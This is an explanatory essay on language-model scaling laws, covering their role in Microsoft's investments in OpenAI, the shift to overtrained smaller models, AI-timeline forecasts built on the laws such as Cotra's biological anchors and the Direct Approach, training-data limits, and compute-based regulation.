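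On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates that he had dismissed the AI laboratories' game-playing systems as stunts (*Thoughts on OpenAI*, Nadella and Scott, 2019). He changed his mind when the laboratories used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, and Google had used that time to put such models into its search engine. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal.

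The same month, Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, they cited in their memo Google's lead, Microsoft's own "gaps in experience and talent", and the need for a customer whose heavy demands on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would show what to build next.

The table lists the reasons recorded at the time of each investment. The 2021 details and the revenue target come from GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents, and the projected return comes from its report on Nadella's testimony.

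| Investment | Reasons in records from the time |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, July 2019 | Google's lead, missing expertise, a demanding customer for Azure |
| Up to $2 billion, March 2021 | Altman's promise to make Microsoft money as quickly as possible |
| $10 billion, January 2023 | A projected return of $92 billion on $13 billion in total, and progress towards a $100 million revenue target |

None of these reasons involves a scaling law. That is unsurprising for the 2019 deal, because Kaplan and colleagues published their paper six months after it. For the later investments, the absence of scaling laws from the documents is weaker evidence that they played no part. Large parts of the documents are still redacted, and Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support a case about OpenAI's duties as a charity, to which forecasts of model loss were barely relevant.

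The laws have a larger role in later recollections. TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025) summarises an interview in which Nadella recalled that Altman came to him in 2019 with the scaling laws paper, by Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, as evidence that large language models could work. The paper did not come out until January 2020, and Sutskever is not one of its authors. Altman may have shown Nadella unpublished results, or Nadella may have been thinking of OpenAI's 2018 analysis of computing trends, which Amodei co-wrote. The account is second-hand and dates from six years after the event, so it is weak evidence that the fitted laws helped persuade Nadella.

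There is better evidence that OpenAI made the general argument for scale. According to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station AM 870 The Answer, OpenAI told Microsoft that its systems would grow far more powerful if it had more data and computing power. Scott testified that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Gates was also sceptical. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Nadella remembers Gates telling him he would burn the money.

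Microsoft committed its first billion dollars to OpenAI in 2019, before the scaling laws were public. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. OpenAI drew on the laws in deciding how to use the machine.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Competition, available money and the visible abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 might have led laboratories and investors to spend just as much without the laws, and much of the record supports this view.

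Language models were already growing very fast before the 2020 paper, so the paper did not drive that earlier growth. Brown and colleagues trace model size from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, a 170-fold increase in about two years. Over the following two years, size grew 32-fold, from that model to PaLM.

Competition for money also predated the scaling laws, and Musk and Altman had concluded well before then that AI would be extremely expensive. Fortune (2024) described emails, later released by OpenAI, in which Musk objected to a plan to raise $100 million at OpenAI's founding because the company would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He later wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman testified that donations of about $50 million fell far short of what the work required, according to The Mendocino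 Voice.

Microsoft's change of mind also fits this account. In 2017 it refused to supply computing power for OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2, because one executive found that the cost made it a "non-starter". Two years later it invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. The main change described in Scott's email is that Google had pulled ahead with BERT.

In a WIRED interview quoted by OnMSFT, Nadella also says he became a believer when GPT-3 turned out to be very good at writing code, although OpenAI had not trained it only on code. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

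OpenAI committed several thousand petaflop-days to GPT-3, a model ten times larger than any comparable one, when the case for doing so was disputed. Another group had recently noted that doubling model size improved the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%. They concluded that further growth by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Kaplan and McCandlish's curves gave OpenAI a specific reason to disagree. GPT-3 then beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 points without worked examples and by 18 with them.

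No public document shows that an investor provided money because of the scaling laws. But if the laws helped persuade OpenAI to train GPT-3, and GPT-3's abilities then persuaded investors, the laws contributed indirectly to the spending. Models were growing so fast that someone would probably have built one of GPT-3's size within a few years anyway, so the laws most likely affected when it happened and which company did it first.

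The evidence that the laws changed how laboratories designed models is much stronger than the evidence that they increased budgets. Competition and spare money can explain the larger budgets, but not why laboratories used nearly all of the increase to add parameters before 2022 and a much larger share of it to train on more text afterwards.

### Smaller models trained for longer

DeepMind's 2022 study gave laboratories a reason to train smaller models on more text, and many soon went far past its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. The smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, has 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model of 2024 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

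The main reason, again, is running costs. Brown and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that a model's training cost should be spread over its whole period of use, and estimated that GPT-3 could generate 100 pages of text for a few cents' worth of electricity. That is little for one user but a great deal for millions. Sardana and colleagues proposed in 2023 that planners should minimise the sum of both costs. For a model with N parameters, the total compute is

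$$C_{\text{total}} = 6ND_{\text{train}} + 2ND_{\text{use}}$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{\text{use}}$ is the number the model will process for its users. Running the model takes more compute than training it once $D_{\text{use}}$ is more than three times $D_{\text{train}}$. For GPT-3, that point comes at 900 billion tokens.

The planner chooses a target loss, uses a scaling law to find the pairs of model size and training data that reach it, and picks the pair with the lowest total compute. In the table below, every model has the same predicted loss, which is what the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size of the small Llama 3 model. The first model in the table is close to compute-optimal. Compute is in units of $10^{23}$ FLOP.

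| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total after 1 trillion tokens of use | Total after 10 trillion | Total after 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion | 0.66 trillion | 1.3 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 67 |
| 16 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 34 |
| 12 billion | 3.4 trillion | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 26 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 23 |

Halving the model from 33 to 16 billion parameters takes little extra training compute, and the compute saved in use makes up for it after about a trillion tokens. Further reductions take much more training compute because, as the model shrinks, its size penalty takes up more of the allowed loss. The data penalty then has to fall further, which requires a rapidly growing amount of text. The 8-billion-parameter model needs more than five times the training compute of the compute-optimal one. Its total compute for training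 and use drops below that of the 12-billion-parameter model only after about 60 trillion tokens of use.

By this calculation, Meta's choice makes sense only if people use the model very heavily. But the calculation leaves out some advantages of small models. They need less memory, so they can run on cheaper machines, and chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when answering users than when training. Anyone can download Llama 3, so most of the running costs also fall on other people, and they may choose a model mainly because it fits on their hardware. The predicted loss for the 8-billion-parameter model could also be wrong by enough to change the ranking, because 1,900 tokens per parameter is far outside the range where the Chinchilla constants are well supported.

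Laboratories no longer follow Chinchilla's recommended ratio of training text to model size for models with many users. They overtrain these models, which means training a smaller model on more text than the ratio recommends. They still need the Chinchilla formula, or one like it, to estimate how much extra text will make up for the smaller size.

### Planning in 2025 and 2026

Meta planned its larger Llama 3 model mainly for low loss and its smaller one to be cheap to run, but trained both on about the same amount of text. The larger model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Meta chose roughly this size by extrapolating from small runs at fixed compute budgets, the method DeepMind had used.

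The leading American laboratories no longer publish the parameter and token counts of their best models, so outsiders can't check what ratio of tokens to parameters they use. GPT-5 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used relatively modest training compute, which suggests that the size of the pretraining run matters less to these laboratories' plans than it did in 2020.

A laboratory now has to divide its compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the finished model, and these uses affect one another. Reasoning models write long passages before they answer, which raises the compute needed to run them. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a great deal of text, so a smaller model saves compute both during that training and in later use. No published law gives the best division among all three. A planner can still use a pretraining curve to choose a model's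 size and amount of data, but must first set the pretraining budget by other means.

Executives still cite scaling laws when they discuss total spending. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interviewer asked Nadella about the $500 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in the following year, and he replied that "these scaling laws seem to be working". Scott, in Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, likewise considers the scaling trend durable and critical to Microsoft's AI platform. Executives often use the term for any improvement that comes from more computing power, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The fitted laws describe only pretraining loss, and much of the money is spent on things other than pretraining. Microsoft's spending related to OpenAI, which a Microsoft executive put at more than $100 billion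 by June 2026, includes building data centres and hosting OpenAI's models as well as the $13 billion investment.

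## Forecasts of AI progress built on the laws

Laboratories use scaling laws to plan their next training run, and forecasters have used them to estimate when AI will be able to do most human work. Such a forecast needs three parts: a scaling law, which relates compute to loss or model size to data; a projection of how fast compute will grow; and a way to link loss, or another property such as model size, to an ability that people care about.

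Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows 100-fold in just under three years, and the 2020 compute law predicts that loss falls by 21%. That growth rate may not hold. An October 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5-fold a year, and if the largest training runs grew only that fast, the same increase would take five years. Even if the compute projection and the law were both right, a forecaster wouldn't know whether a model with a 21% lower loss could do an accountant's job. Most of the uncertainty lies in this step from loss to ability. In the best-known forecast of this kind, different methods for this step give compute requirements that differ by a factor of ten trillion.

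### Following the loss down

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that once researchers have a type of network that scales well, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger versions. In Gwern's view, this behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict so much varied text.

Gwern uses human skill at predicting text to relate a model's loss to its intelligence. The figure Gwern uses for human loss on English is about 0.7 bits per character, and the models of the time were more than 0.4 bits worse. A model in training first learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together, and each of these lowers the loss a lot. Learning to match pronouns to names lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character, because mistakes with pronouns affect few letters. Keeping track of who is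 alive in a story lowers it even less. Gwern concludes that the last small reduction in loss requires most of what we call intelligence, so a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it as well as a person does.

This explains why small improvements in loss might matter a great deal, but models can reach the same average loss in different ways. A model could match the human figure by knowing far more names and facts than any person while still reasoning badly. Gwern also raised doubts, including that the necessary text might not exist and that a model might use its capacity to memorise facts.

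Gwern extended GPT-3's loss curve to 1,000 times its compute and got a loss of 1.24, about 28% below GPT-3's 1.73. Gwern compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which seemed to have halved the loss from 3.3. However, the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the GPT-3 figure uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by only about a quarter, slightly less than the 28% projected for the next step.

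The projection also went well past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to conflict with each other. For the same increase in compute, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a reduction in loss of about 7%. Gwern wrote that he did not know which abilities a lower loss would bring and knew of nobody who did.

The forum writer nostalgebraist described the same argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* but doubted it. The writer accepted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but expected the models to improve mainly at producing text that sounds like the result of abstract reasoning. Later models did learn to solve hard reasoning problems, but much of that improvement came from post-training, so it doesn't show what a lower pretraining loss alone would have achieved.

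In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used measurements to address a question Gwern had left open. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden sorted the results into 11 categories, rescaled each so that guessing scored 0 and the best possible performance scored 1, and plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. Plotting them against model size would have been misleading because all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed.

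Finnveden then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores, and used the 2020 joint formula for model size and data to calculate how much compute each further reduction in loss would take. The method assumes that two models with the same loss are about equally capable, even if one is much smaller and was trained on much more text.

Most categories improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat and then rose quickly. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices, and would become more likely than not at 100,000 to a million times, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software and a shortage of data lowered the latter cost to perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, and cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years could lower it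 to $1 billion to $10 billion.

Finnveden judged that a model with such scores could easily be adapted for customer service, routine office work and research assistance, but probably could not automate most of the economy. No scaling curve supports this second step, from benchmark scores to practical uses. Benchmarks often turn out to be easier than the work they resemble, because a model can exploit patterns in the questions.

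The first forecasting method held up fairly well when Finnveden added GPT-4 to the graphs in 2023, though only four benchmarks could be compared. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions, fell below it on two other tests, and matched it on average. That was slightly disappointing, because GPT-4's better training methods should have put it ahead of a forecast based on compute alone.

### Starting from the brain

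Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report, estimates when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The forecast uses a scaling law but does not predict a model's loss. Cotra warned when releasing the report that its numbers were "very much in flux".

Cotra estimated how much computation a transformative model needs by comparing it with the human brain. If a brain can do everything such a model needs to do, the computation behind the brain may indicate how much the model needs. Cotra made this comparison in several ways and gave each a weight. The table uses the figures for training with 2020 methods from Epoch AI's summary of the report.

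| What the estimate assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short tasks | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, medium tasks | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, long tasks | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
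| As much computation as all nervous systems did during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| All of these are much too low | none | 10% |

The three brain-sized estimates and the genome estimate, which together have 75% of the weight, depend on the scaling law. In each, Cotra started with a model size and had to estimate how much training data it would need. Drawing largely on Kaplan and colleagues, Cotra assumed that the data needed grows as $N^{0.8}$, so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 250 times as much data.

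The training bill then follows from a multiplication:

$$C = (\text{FLOP per subjective second}) \times (\text{data points}) \times (\text{subjective seconds per data point})$$

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second, such as three or four words of text. In round numbers, the brain-sized model uses $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second and needs $10^{14}$ data points. The last factor, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped. Training takes $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP with a horizon of 30 seconds, $3 \times 10^{34}$ with 30,000 seconds (about eight hours), and $3 \times 10^{37}$ with 30 million seconds (about a year). These totals are close to the medians in the table.

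Predicting the next word has a very short horizon because the model gets feedback at every token. Running a company might have a long one. Cotra considered horizons from one second to one billion seconds, a range that alone changes the estimated training compute by a factor of a billion, and called horizon length the largest source of uncertainty.

Cotra then projected cheaper computing, better algorithms and higher spending. From these, Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

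Daniel Dewey relied heavily on Cotra's work for a shorter estimate, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021). Dewey assumed that over the next 20 to 50 years the largest projects might spend $1 billion to $100 billion on a training run, and that each dollar would buy between 100 and a million times as much computation as in 2020. These assumptions give runs of $10^{28}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP.

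Dewey's benchmark is whatever a brain can do in one second, because he theorized that a model can chain such steps into longer reasoning. From estimates of the brain's computing power, Dewey calculated that a model with between 2 trillion and 20 quadrillion ($2 \times 10^{16}$) parameters should be able to match this. He meant the estimate as an upper limit, since most tasks use only part of the brain. The affordable training runs covered much of this range, so Dewey concluded that models had a reasonable chance of matching human abilities on all but the hardest tasks to train.

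Dewey also used the 2020 joint formula to relate compute to model size. As a check, Dewey applied it to GPT-3's compute and got 127 billion parameters, compared with the actual 175 billion. Dewey counted about ten operations per parameter per token. With the usual six, the formula gives 170 billion parameters and about 310 billion tokens, almost exactly GPT-3's design. The match may be a coincidence, but it could explain why OpenAI departed from its own published allocation rule.

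### What the 2022 revision did to the forecasts

The advice from Hoffmann and colleagues to train smaller models on more text raised forecasts of the compute needed for an optimally trained model of a given size, because such a model needed more text. It also lowered forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss, because laboratories had been dividing their compute badly between model size and text.

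Gopher shows both effects. The Chinchilla paper projected that a well-trained model of Gopher's size would take 17.2 times the compute that DeepMind used. But with a better split between size and data, DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Forecasters should therefore have expected a good model with 280 billion parameters to come later than they had thought, and a model with Gopher's loss to come sooner.

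The size of the first effect depends on which rule a forecaster had been using. The table shows what each rule implies for a model 100,000 times as large as an existing one.

| Rule | Exponent for data | Increase in data | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 allocation rule | 0.37 | 71 times | 7 million times |
| 2020 joint formula | 0.74 | 5,000 times | 500 million times |
| Cotra's report | 0.8 | 10,000 times | 1 billion times |
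| Chinchilla | 1 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Finnveden and Dewey used the joint formula because they expected the 2020 compute law to fail for very large models. Cotra's exponent is close to the formula's. The revision therefore affected all three forecasts much less than it would have affected a forecast based on the allocation rule.

The researcher Jacob Hilton worked out the effect on Cotra's forecast as soon as the paper appeared. If transformative models are 100,000 times as large as current ones, they need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated, which delays them by a few years to the extent that one relies on the brain-sized estimates. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist pointed out that this was odd, because the discovery should speed up real AI progress, yet it moves Cotra's forecast back. This happens because the forecast fixes the number of parameters in advance.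 It predicts when a model that uses enough compute to run will arrive, and doesn't account for smaller models getting better in the meantime. nostalgebraist added that the change mattered less than it seemed, because Cotra had allowed for a wide range of exponents, including 1 and above.

Dewey later added a note that the estimate didn't take Chinchilla into account, and correcting for this changes it a lot. The table compares Dewey's smallest and largest brain-equivalent models under the joint formula, with its constants for text, and under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

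| Parameters | Tokens, joint formula | Tokens, 20 per parameter | Compute, joint formula (FLOP) | Compute, 20 per parameter (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| $2 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ | $4 \times 10^{17}$ | $2 \times 10^{32}$ | $5 \times 10^{34}$ |

The smaller model would still be well within Dewey's budgets. The larger one, which had been comfortably affordable, would cost about five times as much as the most expensive run Dewey considered.

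The revision has the opposite effect on Finnveden's forecast, which is based on the loss. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), an update that still used the 2020 laws, notes that the Chinchilla laws would predict faster progress.

Cotra published new dates for transformative AI in August 2022, four months after the Chinchilla paper. The median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022). An abstract of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reasons it lists for the earlier dates are a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress.

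Cotra acknowledged that, after Chinchilla, the report's exponent of 0.8 should be 1. In Cotra's model, that correction makes the forecast date later, so Chinchilla isn't one of the reasons for the earlier date.

One reader of the update argued that Chinchilla undermined the comparison between brains and models. An animal can get twice the training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are very hard to evolve. Brains may therefore be too large for the amount they learn, as Gopher was, and a smaller model trained on more data might match a person. Others replied that a larger brain learns faster from new experience, which is much of what we mean by intelligence, and that evolution itself may count as a long period of training. Nobody has a scaling law for brains that could settle the disagreement.

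### When the text runs out

Chinchilla also made the supply of text central to forecasting. In *chinchilla's wild implications* (July 2022), nostalgebraist put the sizes of the leading models into DeepMind's formula and concluded that data, not model size, was now the main constraint. nostalgebraist also estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available, little more than twice what Chinchilla had used.

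In *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, Nardo (2022) estimated when laboratories would reach such a limit. Across 45 language models published from 2018 to 2022, the number of training tokens grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025. If laboratories followed DeepMind's advice instead, they would reach that number in December 2023. Once they reached the limit, all additional compute would have to go into larger models.

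Reaching the limit would slow progress gradually. The table starts with a model with 160 billion parameters trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, and shows how much of its reducible loss (the part above the irreducible loss) would remain as compute grows. The figures are long extrapolations from the corrected Chinchilla formula, so only the general pattern is reliable.

| Increase in compute | Reducible loss left if data grows too | Reducible loss left if data stays fixed |
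|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 66% | 71% |
| 100 times | 44% | 58% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 52% |

The first tenfold increase helps almost as much without new text as with it. After a thousandfold increase, the model is close to the limit set by its text, about 48%.

The estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens was much too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024. Finnveden came closer in 2020 with a rougher guess that laboratories could use at least ten times the trillion or so tokens in the largest public web collection.

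Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the most careful estimate of when training data will run out in *Will we run out of data?* In the first version, from 2022, they expected laboratories to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, partly because well-filtered web pages had proved as useful as edited text and partly because models could usefully train on the same text several times. They put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

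That period has begun, but without published token counts outsiders can't tell how close the leading laboratories are to running out of data. Data needs depend less on the size of the run than on how far a laboratory overtrains. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, a small part of the estimated stock, but nearly 180 trillion at the ratio Meta used for its small Llama 3 model. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 were still falling, so any shortage has not yet stopped progress in pretraining.

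Laboratories can also get around a shortage by training on audio, video or model-generated text. A reader of Nardo's post suggested having models write training text and keeping only what passes a check. The 2022 formula has one term for data, which treats tokens from textbooks and spam alike, so it can't show how much such text would help.

Nardo was more optimistic about the data limit. People learn from far less text than models do, so Nardo argued that models should be able to use data more efficiently. Nardo compared this to learning that a runner set a good time with untied shoelaces, which should raise our expectations for the second half of the race. A commenter objected that anyone can tie a shoelace, but nobody yet knew how to make models learn from as little text as people do, and research can stall for years. A data shortage makes forecasts depend more on discoveries, which are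 harder to predict than chip purchases.

### A bridge made from the formula

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that, unlike Cotra's report, does not rely on comparisons with the human brain. They criticised her report as highly complex, with "numerous free variables" and a very wide range of results. The Direct Approach uses the Chinchilla formula to link training compute to AI capability.

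Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge knows exactly how probable each token is under both, every human-written token gives a little evidence against the model. The average amount of evidence per token equals the model's reducible loss, $L - E$. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs evidence totalling $\ln 100$, or 4.6, so the number of tokens required is

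$$k \approx \frac{4.6}{L - E}$$

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.157, and the judge needs about 29 tokens to tell the model's text from a person's. For a compute-optimal run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the reducible loss is lower, at 0.063, so the judge needs more tokens, about 73.

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model can do an expert's job of writing a scientific paper if nobody can tell its work from the expert's over the length of the paper. The compute needed to reach that point is then an upper limit on the compute needed to do the job, because a model might do useful science while writing in an obviously different way. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the compute requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when it will be met.

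Real judges are much worse than the ideal one, so the method also requires an estimate of how many times more text a person needs than the ideal judge. The result depends heavily on this estimate. The next table applies the argument to a 10,000-token paper.

| Text a person needs, compared with the ideal judge | Training compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The same amount | about $10^{38}$ |
| 10 times as much | about $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
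| 100 times as much | about $6 \times 10^{26}$ |

The Direct Approach has fewer free variables than Cotra's report, but one of them, human skill, can move the forecast nearly as far as all of Cotra's anchors together. A hundredfold difference in human skill changes the compute estimate by a factor of more than 100 billion, because loss falls slowly with compute.

The irreducible loss causes a similar problem. The method depends on the small difference between $L$ and $E$, but two fits to almost the same DeepMind data give 1.82 and 1.89 for $E$. That gap is larger than the reducible loss of 0.063 in the example above. *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method on the Effective Altruism Forum, also discusses the inconsistencies that Epoch AI found in the Chinchilla results. Besiroglu used the original formula for this forecast and, a year later, was the lead author of the paper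 that corrected them.

Two further objections concern what the loss measures. Scientific papers cover experiments and failed ideas only briefly, so a model could learn to write convincing papers without being able to do the research. The loss also misses what post-training adds, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed, so the upper limit could be much too high.

### How the dates have held up

People have checked Cotra's forecast more closely than any other, although nobody can fully score it until transformative AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra was right to treat compute as the main driver, but that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. It attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress.

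In Cotra's model and a later version of it, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows about 3.6-fold a year. The actual rate, based on figures from Epoch AI, was about 10.7-fold. Spending and hardware prices were close to the forecast, but algorithms improved about threefold a year, not the expected 30%. Cotra had based the estimate for algorithms mainly on a study of image recognition, lowered that study's rate because real progress might be harder, and acknowledged that this part of the model had the least research behind it. The threefold rate is close to the one Ho and colleagues later found for language models.

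After five years, the difference between the two growth rates amounts to a factor of about 230, far more than the tenfold correction from Chinchilla. The table shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's three brain-sized estimates, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming constant growth. (Cotra expected growth to slow down, which is one reason the report's own dates are later.)

| Estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
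|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | $10^{32}$ | 2035 | 2028 |
| Medium tasks | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long tasks | $10^{37}$ | 2044 | 2033 |

At the faster rate, a disagreement of five orders of magnitude over the bridge shifts the date by only five years. Astral Codex Ten similarly finds that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The dates are therefore less sensitive to the bridge than the compute estimates are, but if spending or algorithmic progress slowed sharply, the choice of bridge could again change the date by decades.

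When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into the later version of Cotra's model, the model gave a date of 2030, which Astral Codex Ten notes matches current opinion. This agreement is weak evidence that the brain is the right comparison, because Crox's correction changed only the growth rates. If effective compute keeps growing at the recent rate, it will pass the short-task estimate in about 2028, providing the first real test of one of the model's brain-based estimates.

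## What the laws were taken to mean for policy

The scaling laws have influenced how governments try to regulate frontier models. From the 2020 laws, people inferred that governments could anticipate AI progress and prepare for it, and that a few well-funded developers would lead because more spending produces more capable models. They took the 2022 revision to mean that regulators should count training compute instead of parameters, that data matters as much as model size, and that capable models would be smaller and so spread more easily. Legislators have acted mainly on the inference about compute. In late 2026, senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss limits on loss itself.

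### Foresight and concentration

A developer can forecast the loss of a planned run, but a government wants to know what models will be able to do in a given year. Those capabilities also depend on when companies start their runs and how fast their methods improve. Extending OpenAI's pre-2026 trend from GPT-4.5 would have given an expected loss of about 0.84 in November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 that month.

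Even a correct forecast of loss would not have told governments which abilities to prepare for. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki connects GPT-4's level of loss with the first productive chain-of-thought reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He drew these connections after the event. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The laws are therefore a better reason for general preparations, such as paying people to test new models, than for a defence against a specific danger expected in a specific year. Ganguli and colleagues gave governments much the same advice in 2022.

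The inference about concentration has held for the very best models. In the capability scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which run to December 2025, the twelve best models all come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. But these companies' lead is short. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, scored 145 in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 142 and three months after o3 scored 147.

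The size of a single training run is also a weaker guide to who leads than it was in 2020. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that compute reflects the pace of the frontier less accurately than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Finding those algorithms also takes money for researchers and computing power, so wealthy companies may keep their lead, but for reasons that a pretraining loss curve doesn't describe.

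### Equal compute, different sizes

Before 2022, people usually compared language models by parameter count. The Chinchilla study showed why a rule based on parameter count would work badly. The table compares two hypothetical models trained with the same compute, with losses predicted from the corrected Chinchilla constants.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
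| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Size penalty | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| Data penalty | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| Predicted loss | 1.918 | 1.920 |
| Compute per token in use (FLOP) | $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Storage, at two bytes per parameter | 2,000 gigabytes | 200 gigabytes |

A rule for models with more than 500 billion parameters would cover only the larger of the two models, although their predicted losses are practically the same. Both would be covered by a rule for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

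The smaller model is also more likely to spread. It fits on a tenth as many chips, needs a tenth as much compute to run, and takes a tenth as long to copy. A rule based on parameter count would therefore exempt the model that is harder to control after release.

Epoch AI's scores for real models support the case against counting parameters. Gopher is much larger than Chinchilla and used a similar amount of compute, but it scores 104 to Chinchilla's 111. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scores 115, while the Llama 3 model with 8 billion scores 117. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both pairs, so the scores don't prove that the smaller models are better. But if size were a good measure, a 67-fold difference should have produced an obvious gap in the scores. Compute also ranks PaLM and Llama 3 in the wrong order, though by much less, since PaLM used about 3.5 times as much.

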